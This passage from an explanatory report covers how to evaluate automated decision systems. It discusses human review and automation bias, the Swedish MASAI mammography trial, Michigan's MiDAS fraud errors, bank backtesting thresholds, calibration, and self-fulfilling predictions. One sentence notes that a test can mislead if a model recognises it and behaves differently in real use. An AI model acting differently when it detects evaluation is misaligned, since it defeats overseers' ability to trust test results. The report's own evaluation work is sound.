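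Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). By the rule of three, how much that record shows depends on how many times its cars have encountered a school bus with cameras since then, and the period includes the summer holidays. Waymo's overall crash record, which it also cited, does not show whether it has fixed this fault. The failure recurred after the November update, but the evidence so far does not establish whether it became rarer or has now stopped.

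### Cases that nobody thought to test

Every method so far depends on someone deciding what to vary. Ten features of a road scene with five possible values each already give almost ten million combinations, and testers will try only a small fraction of them. In 2026 Waymo had to recall its software for two more situations. NHTSA (2026) describes cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and a separate NHTSA notice describes cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Engineers can easily imagine floods and roadworks, but it is harder to anticipate the particular combination of speed, road layout and sensor readings that leads the car to do the wrong thing.

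An agency can estimate what share of future claims will be of a kind it has not yet seen. It sorts a random sample of claims into kinds, then divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of claims in the sample. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If 60 kinds appear once each in 3,000 claims, about 2% of future claims will be of a kind not in the sample. The estimate doesn't show what those claims will look like or whether the screener will get them wrong, and it fails if the mix of claims changes.

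Any test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently in real use.

When testers cannot cover a situation, the operator can keep the system out of it. Waymo did this before it had a permanent repair for either of the new faults. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps to keep cars away from floods, and it restricted freeway driving because of the construction zones. Similarly, the agency could send every unfamiliar type of claim straight to a caseworker, without showing the caseworker a score. This takes staff time and requires a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar claims, but nobody has to predict how the screener would fail on them.

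## Does a person checking each decision catch the system's errors?

A caseworker who reviews the screener's decisions may know things that no database holds, such as how the end of the fishing season affects a family's income. How many errors the caseworker catches depends largely on which claims they read and whether they know the screener's answer before deciding. The agency makes both choices when it designs the review. (A review that the claimant requests is an appeal, which is a separate layer.)

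### Three ways to arrange the check

**The person decides first.** The caseworker reads the claim and records a decision before learning whether the screener flagged it. Both may still make the same mistake, because the claim is hard or because the same manual misled them, but the screener's mistake can't cause the caseworker's. Caseworkers would have much more to read, since they would have to review all 100,000 claims instead of the 6,500 flagged ones. The agency also needs a third person to settle disagreements, because the final decision is no longer independent if the caseworker can switch to the screener's answer.

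*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged it.

**The person sees the output first.** The caseworker opens a claim with the flag already showing, then confirms or overturns it. This is quicker, but it can cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose a caseworker who had not seen the flags would wrongly find 20% of the 4,900 falsely flagged claims suspicious, or 980. If seeing the flag raises that share to 50%, 2,450 honest claimants remain under suspicion. The caseworker is just as skilled as before, but now makes the same error as the system more often.

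**The system sends only some cases to a person.** If caseworkers read only flagged claims, they can't find improper claims the screener missed. They also know the screener's answer before they start, because every claim they read was flagged. The agency can hide the answer by mixing in some unflagged claims. This also gives caseworkers a small chance of finding misses, because 2,000 unflagged claims drawn at random would include only about nine improper ones.

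### When does a reviewer improve on the system?

A reviewer with the final say can correct the system's wrong decisions but can also spoil its right ones. If *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils, review reduces errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

A mediocre reviewer can improve a poor system but make a good one worse. Suppose a reviewer wrongly changes 5% of a system's correct decisions. If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must correct more than 45% of its errors to reduce the total number of errors. But three quarters of the screener's flags are wrong, so the same reviewer would reduce the total there by correcting just 2% of the errors.

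*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

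When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination of the two outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. People with help must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors the AI made per hundred bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

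The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain is based on only 34 results and could be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

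Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI on almost entirely different studies and found similar results. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

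AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different family check more, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The comparison is also demanding. When people and an AI are about equally good, luck partly determines which scores higher in an experiment, so the higher score tends to be slightly inflated. An agency also may not know in advance which of the two is better.

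People can also underuse good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance.

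One way to avoid both problems is to give people and the AI separate parts of the job. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments did so according to a fixed plan, too few to show whether it works. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

### What happens to radiologists when the AI is wrong?

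In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias by deliberately giving radiologists some wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggested ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

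The first two columns of figures give the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated wrongly. The last column applies those rates to 28 correct suggestions and 12 incorrect ones.

| Radiologists | Errors when the AI was right | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 19% | 75% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 18% | 55% | 29% |

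The advice was wrong 30% of the time, so a radiologist who always copied it would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and only slightly.

Every rating came with advice, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made unaided. The 12 mammograms may have been harder than the others. A wrong rating may be only one step from the correct one on the scale, so it doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

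In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, with and without an AI's marks. On some scans the AI had marked harmless anatomy as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Because each group had so few readers, the experiment is better evidence that false marks can mislead people than that they don't mislead experts.

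Training people about AI may not be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had received this training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A caseworker who can look up a wage in seconds is therefore likely to catch more errors than one who must call an employer and wait.

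Automation bias may be weaker in some real settings. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors in a real-world trial had copied a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were nearly impossible to tell apart from those of doctors who had not received the chatbot's assessments. But the doctors may have either checked the assessments carefully or ignored them, and the similarity doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

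### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for deliberately dividing work between people and AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could help decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

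Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their mammograms, to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The women did not know which group they were in. The radiologists did, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but hid the marks at first, and the radiologists were told to reveal them only at the end of their reading. The trial combined all three arrangements, because radiologists saw the score before deciding, saw the marks after a first look, and gave a second reading only to the mammograms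 the AI selected.

| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false flags.

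The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have more interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years if none is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the new method passed because the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase.

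This result doesn't show that reading with AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases". It also reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. The women were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and early treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the trial's figure for sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from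 breast cancer.

MASAI also complicates the case for keeping the human check independent. The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The radiologists did not always defer to the software. They were told to recall every woman whose mammogram it placed in the highest-risk group, meant to be the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of those women.

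Hernström and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to a single radiologist found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that giving radiologists the AI's information while they read may explain part of the difference, but the earlier studies also used different software, so the comparison can't establish this.

The trial shows that one radiologist using this AI, with a second for the riskiest mammograms, can match or beat two radiologists without it. It can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because the AI didn't decide alone in any group. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced and read thousands of mammograms a year, unlike a caseworker with two minutes per claim. The trial also used only one AI product, on images from one manufacturer's machines.

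Allocating readers by AI score can leave mammograms that precede a cancer with only one reader. In a different set of mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that two versions of a commercial AI each gave the top score to only about 45% of those that preceded an interval cancer, with the newer version doing no better than the old one. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have had a single reader. A second reader might not have helped much, since some interval cancers are invisible at the earlier screening.

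### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's experience with an automated system called MiDAS is much less encouraging. The state's unemployment agency used it to identify fraud and impose penalties from October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases. The computer decided many of these alone, while others had what the agency called "some level of staff involvement".

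The agency later reviewed both the computer-only cases and those with staff involvement. The figures for the computer-only cases come from Michigan Building Trades (2017), and those for the others come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
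|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 48% |

The second row is an interim count, with about half of the 28,000 such cases reviewed.

Cases involving staff had a much lower error rate, but staff involvement may not have caused all of the difference. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and those that reached a person may already have been stronger. The agency also did not say what the staff did, which could range from investigating the whole file to completing one step.

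Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings were reversed. According to the agency, 72% of these reversals involved averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Spread over 13 weeks, the $6,000 looks like about $460 every week, even when the person was out of work, so an honest claim looks fraudulent. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The computer and the staff shared this faulty rule, and a staff member who accepted it would have confirmed the computer's finding, however carefully they read the file.

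Some of the other errors were easier for a person to catch. In 15% of the reversals, the agency learned something new by contacting the claimant, which it could have done the first time. In another 7.5%, the relevant information was already on file but had arrived after the decision.

Some people may not have been innocent even though the agency reversed the findings against them. In the wage-averaging cases, it reversed the finding whenever the employer didn't supply weekly figures, which happened often. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the agency says that was roughly the number of people in all the cases, including those it upheld. The settlement with claimants was $20 million.

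Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a new law then barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification. That law would prevent more findings like those in the first row of the table, but the second row shows how much error can remain when people are involved.

### Can a rule requiring human review do harm?

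In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), public policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found evidence that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring it can still make a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who approved the decision.

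The British child benefit checks partly fit his argument, because HMRC could say that its staff had decided to suspend the payments, even though most families in the first rollout were eligible. Time pressure makes such failures more likely. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

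MASAI and the bird experiment show that people can work well with AI under some conditions, so the first part of Green's argument doesn't hold everywhere. Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to support any human oversight with evidence that it works, and to get democratic approval before they start. The disagreement is therefore mainly over whether an agency may assume that its reviewers catch errors or must show that they do.

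### Measuring the reviewers

An agency can estimate how many errors its caseworkers catch by planting cases whose right answers it already knows, as Dratsch and colleagues did in their experiment. Suppose it adds 200 wrong flags and 200 right ones to the caseworkers' ordinary work without saying which they are. It needs both kinds because a caseworker who overturned every flag would catch all the wrong ones. If the caseworkers clear 120 of the wrong flags and 20 of the right ones, they correct about 60% of errors, give or take 7 percentage points, and wrongly overturn about 10% of right decisions.

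At those rates, reviewers of the 6,500 real flags would clear 2,940 of the 4,900 wrong ones and 160 of the 1,600 right ones. That is a large improvement, but 1,960 of the remaining 3,400 flags, or 58%, would still be wrong. An agency that knew this would have good reason not to stop payments based on a reviewed flag.

The same test can measure automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees might have chosen that answer without the AI. The agency can allow for this by hiding the flag from a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. If the two halves do equally well, showing the flag does little harm.

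It should repeat the test from time to time, because reviewers may lose skill as they come to rely on the system. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than AI use may have caused the drop.

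Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the agency must remove them before anyone receives a letter. Caseworkers may try harder if they know some cases are tests. That would be welcome if it lasted, but if it happened only during the test, the results would overstate how well caseworkers normally catch errors. More fundamentally, an agency can plant only the errors it recognises. Before the Department of Labor intervened, Michigan's agency would have marked a fraud finding based on averaged wages as correct, and scored any reviewer who overturned it as wrong.

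## How can predictions be compared with what later happened?

Later events can expose errors that an organisation didn't know to plant among its test cases. If the benefits agency's screener gives each claim in a group an 80% chance of being improper, and thorough investigations find that only half of them are, the screener has a fault, even if nobody yet knows what it is. US banking guidance calls this kind of comparison outcomes analysis.

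### Setting up the comparison

The agency has to store each prediction before anyone knows the outcome, along with the date, the model version and whatever staff did in response. If it recalculates scores later, the claimant's file may contain information that the screener did not have at the time, which would make the screener look more accurate than it was.

An organization comparing predictions with outcomes has to decide in advance what counts as the outcome and how long to wait for it. If staff choose the definition after seeing the results, they can pick the one that makes the model look best. The lender studied in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

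The next step is to link each prediction to its outcome, which is often the most expensive part. *AI Monitoring*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, warns that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to do this comprehensively, and that most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. The records that can't be linked are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, a claimant who has changed surname is harder to trace, and may also be someone the screener gets wrong. The agency should report how many predictions it could not link, and trace a sample of them by hand.

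Finally, the agency compares predictions with outcomes, overall and for groups such as seasonal workers, and sets a threshold at which someone must act. IHI recommends setting in advance the schedule, the measures and the threshold for a formal re-evaluation. Some hospitals make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model.

### Calibration and the Brier score

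A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A single case can't show whether a model is calibrated. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* gives the example of 1,000 intensive care patients, each with a predicted 90% chance of dying. About 100 of them should survive, and a number close to that would support the model.

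Suppose the screener attaches a probability to every flag, and investigators establish the truth about 1,000 flagged claims.

| Predicted chance that the claim is improper | Claims | Found improper | Observed share | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 63 |
| 80% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 62 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 170 |

The screener is well calibrated in the first two rows and far too confident in the third. The last column is for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the claim was improper and 0 if it was not:

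Brier score = sum of (prediction − outcome)² ÷ number of predictions

In the first row, each of the 50 improper claims contributes (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and each of the 450 proper ones contributes 0.1², or 0.01, for a total of 45. The total across all rows is 170, so the score for all 1,000 claims is 170 ÷ 1,000, or 0.17. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. If the screener had predicted 55% in the third row, its score would have been about 0.158.

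Calibration isn't enough by itself. A screener that gave every one of these claims a 25% chance would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it wouldn't help the agency choose which to investigate first. Its Brier score would be about 0.188, which is worse than the overconfident screener's.

Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), depends only on how the claims are ranked. It is the probability that a randomly chosen improper claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen proper one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The screener's AUC here is 0.74, and it would stay the same if the prediction in the third row fell from 80% to 55%, because the order of the claims would not change. IHI describes a model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual standard, but most of the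 patients it flagged as high-risk did not return.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 60 of the 300 claims in the second row came from seasonal workers, and 6 of those were improper, compared with 84 of the other 240. The screener predicted 30% for everyone, but the true rates were 10% for seasonal workers and 35% for the rest. If the seasonal workers' real risk were 30%, the agency would expect about 18 improper claims among their 60, give or take 3 or 4, so a count of 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

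### How bank supervisors set a threshold

Any comparison will show some mismatch by chance, so the agency needs a rule for when to act. Bank supervisors have had one since the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The rule applies to models that estimate each day a loss that the bank's trading should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

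Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, and supervisors generally do nothing. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank normally has to hold more capital unless it can show its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume the model is faulty. The table uses the Committee's own probabilities.

| Share of days the model really covers | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Chance of five or more | Chance of ten or more |
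|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 99.5% | 80.5% |

A single threshold would work badly. With a threshold of five exceptions, supervisors would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine each year. With a threshold of ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept 97% of models that produce twice as many exceptions as they should. Two thresholds let the response depend on the strength of the evidence. Small differences in coverage also matter more than they seem to. If daily results follow a normal distribution, covering 99% of days instead of 97% requires loss estimates that are nearly 25% larger.

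The Basel Committee's current rules, *Internal models approach*, keep the same thresholds but call the yellow zone amber. The multiplier that helps set the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to between 1.70 and 1.92 in amber and 2 in red. If a bank can't calculate the result or the risk estimate for a day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. An agency could apply the same principle to claims it fails to link.

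Banks must also explain every exception. The 1996 framework distinguishes four kinds of cause: faults in the system, such as an overseas office reporting its positions wrongly; a model that is too crude; bad luck or unusual markets; and trades made after the bank calculated the estimate. The probability calculation assumes that each day is independent. If one market upheaval causes ten exceptions, they are closer to one failure than to ten. The Committee allows supervisors to take this into account, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

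Banks can compare predictions with outcomes unusually easily because they know each outcome by the next day. They can also remove the effect of their own later actions by calculating what they would have gained or lost if they had left their positions unchanged overnight. In contrast, a hospital cannot calculate what would have happened to a patient without treatment.

### When the decision hides the outcome

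A lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but never learns whether those it refused would have. Outcomes are called selective labels when the decision itself determines which of them can be seen. The benefits agency has the same problem if it investigates only flagged claims, because it can't count the claims it should have flagged but didn't.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty of evaluating a new system with data that the old system produced. Kozodoi and colleagues could measure how misleading such data can be because a company that made small loans in Spain had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of the 39,579 applicants the company had accepted in the usual way, 39% failed to repay on time, compared with 66% of those in the random sample.

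The company had historically approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If that was also true of the period these figures cover, they imply that 73% to 84% of the refused applicants would have failed to repay on time and the remaining 16% to 27% would have been good customers. The company could not have known about these good customers without the random sample.

Testing a new model only on accepted applicants gave an AUC that was typically wrong by about 0.12, a large error for a model whose real AUC was about 0.80. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to about 0.01 by including the refused applicants as well. They repeatedly simulated an outcome for each one, using an existing estimate of that person's risk, and averaged the results. This costs little, but the lender must keep data on people it has turned away. The risk estimates must also be reasonable, and only the random sample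 could show that they were good enough here.

Whether statistics can correct for the missing outcomes depends on why the organisation made each decision. If a lender always followed a score based on recorded facts, analysts can give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, as long as such applicants exist. But a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may notice something in court that isn't in the file. Released defendants may then differ from detained ones, even if their files look identical. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

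### Warnings that defeat themselves

Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a dangerous infection without treatment. Its warnings lead doctors to treat all of them, which halves the risk, so about 150 fall ill instead of 300. If the prediction is simply compared with the outcome, the model will appear to overstate the risk by a factor of two, although its estimate was correct and the treatment prevented about 150 infections.

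Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that the models whose predictions lead to the most successful treatments may look the least accurate, because treatment prevents the outcomes they predicted. Doctors might then lose trust in these models and stop using them. Retraining could be just as harmful. Suppose treatment lowers a group's risk from 30% to 15%. If the hospital retrains the model on these treated patients, the model will learn to predict a 15% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they will stop treating this group, and the real risk will return to 30%.

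The Brier score would not reveal the problem. A 30% prediction for this group scores 0.21 before treatment and 0.15 after, which looks like an improvement even though the model is no longer calibrated. The score falls because illness has become rarer, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between groups or years with different event rates.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow the model's advice. If doctors treated only half of the 1,000 patients, chosen without regard to risk, about 225 would fall ill. If the gap between predictions and outcomes grows as more doctors act on the warnings, that is evidence that the treatment works, but not proof, because the patients they choose to treat may differ from the others.

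### Predictions that fulfil themselves

A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a machine for oxygenating the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients. The machine may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital never finds out because it doesn't offer it to them.

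Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful model can appear to become more accurate once doctors use it. Their example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, a hospital treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

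To illustrate the effect on the AUC, suppose there are 500 patients of each kind, and the model gives those with slow-growing tumours a higher chance of surviving for six months.

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

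A hundred more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises. With only two groups, the AUC can be written as

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours − share of deaths who had slow-growing tumours)

When the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, fewer of the survivors come from that group, so the first share rises, here from 60% to 75%. More of the deaths come from that group, so the second share falls, from 40% to 33%. Both changes raise the AUC. The AUC rises for the same reason whenever a hospital that used to treat everyone withdraws an effective treatment from the group with the worse outlook, however accurate the model was to begin with.

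A falling AUC can also mean that patients are doing either better or worse. Suppose two hospitals begin treating only the patients a model identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, and the AUC falls at both. If the first hospital previously treated nobody, the fall means that the treatment is helping high-risk patients. If the second previously treated everybody, it means that low-risk patients are doing worse without the treatment.

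Calibration does worsen in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But it also worsens when a warning helps prevent the predicted outcome, so a mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether the model caused it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, either treatment decisions did not change or they changed only for patients whose outcome the treatment could not affect. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which goes too far. If a model led the hospital to withhold radiotherapy only from patients whose survival it would not improve, the model would remain calibrated and those patients would be spared the side effects.

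The proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model distinguishes only two groups. Real models use many facts about each patient, and doctors don't always follow the models. These differences limit the use of the AUC to diagnose harm in practice, but one example is enough to show that good accuracy after deployment does not prove a model is safe.

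### Late outcomes and poor substitutes

Some outcomes take years to appear. The Swedish mammography trial had to wait up to two years to count the cancers diagnosed between screenings. Counting too early can mislead, because cases that finish quickly may differ from the rest, as they did in HMRC's child benefit checks. The agency can partly avoid this by comparing claims of the same age, such as all those decided six months ago, and separately counting those whose outcome is still unknown. If it waits longer, it may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

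Organisations therefore often use a substitute that is available sooner. The benefits agency might treat a caseworker's final decision as the truth, or count a claim as improper if the claimant never replies to a letter. But the letter may have gone to an old address. If the caseworker and the screener both rely on the same faulty rule, as in Michigan, the comparison will show close agreement even though both are wrong.

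More data of the same kind can't reveal this. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that when recorded outcomes differ between two groups, the records alone can't show whether the groups really differ or their outcomes were recorded differently. It suggests comparing the recorded outcome with others that should be correlated with it, or reviewing a subset of records much more closely. The agency could ask experienced investigators to re-examine 200 closed claims from the original evidence, without showing them the score or the earlier decision.

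### Shadow running and randomly withheld warnings

In shadow running, nobody acts on the model's predictions, so the predictions can't affect the outcomes. If the infection model runs this way for six months and 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk fall ill, it is calibrated under the hospital's existing care. The drawback is that these patients receive no extra help, even when the model is right. Shadow running also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. A lender that runs a new model in the background still sees repayments only from applicants whom its old process accepted. And shadow running doesn't show what will happen once people act on the predictions, so the radiotherapy model would have passed this test.

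A hospital can test whether a model's warnings are accurate, and whether acting on them helps, by hiding them for a randomly chosen group of patients. Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of falling ill, and the hospital withholds the warnings for 100 of them, who then receive no treatment. About 30 of the 100 fall ill, give or take 5, compared with 15% of the others. The hospital learns that the model was right and that acting on its warnings helps, but about 15 people fall ill who would otherwise have stayed well. That would be hard to justify if doctors already knew that the treatment worked. It is easier to defend when the warnings are unproven, or when the hospital can't treat everyone anyway.

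Doctors who see warnings for some patients may start to treat their other patients differently too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomly choosing which doctors or other caregivers get access to the model, and comparing the health of patients whose caregivers have access with that of patients whose caregivers don't, instead of measuring the model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the gold standard, but add that they are often expensive, hard to organise or unethical, and can take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed.

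Another option is to build a model that predicts what would happen to the patient with and without the treatment. The hospital could then compare each prediction with what happened to patients who received that form of care. But the developers need data from randomised trials, or must assume that they know every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### Random approvals and random checks

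A lender can approve some applicants at random, as the Spanish company did. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls this very costly, because the lender has to lend to people it would normally refuse. At the rates that Kozodoi and colleagues report, the 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad ones than the same number of ordinary loans would have. Elsewhere, they assume an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the debt on default. On those assumptions, the extra defaults would cost roughly $117,000. Some of the borrowers would also have taken on debts they could not repay.

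The benefits agency can more easily investigate a random sample of its unflagged claims, but a sample of 1,000 will contain only about four of the 400 misses, too few for a good estimate. If the agency finds exactly four, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses is about 100 to 950. Since the screener caught 1,600 improper claims, its catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 94%.

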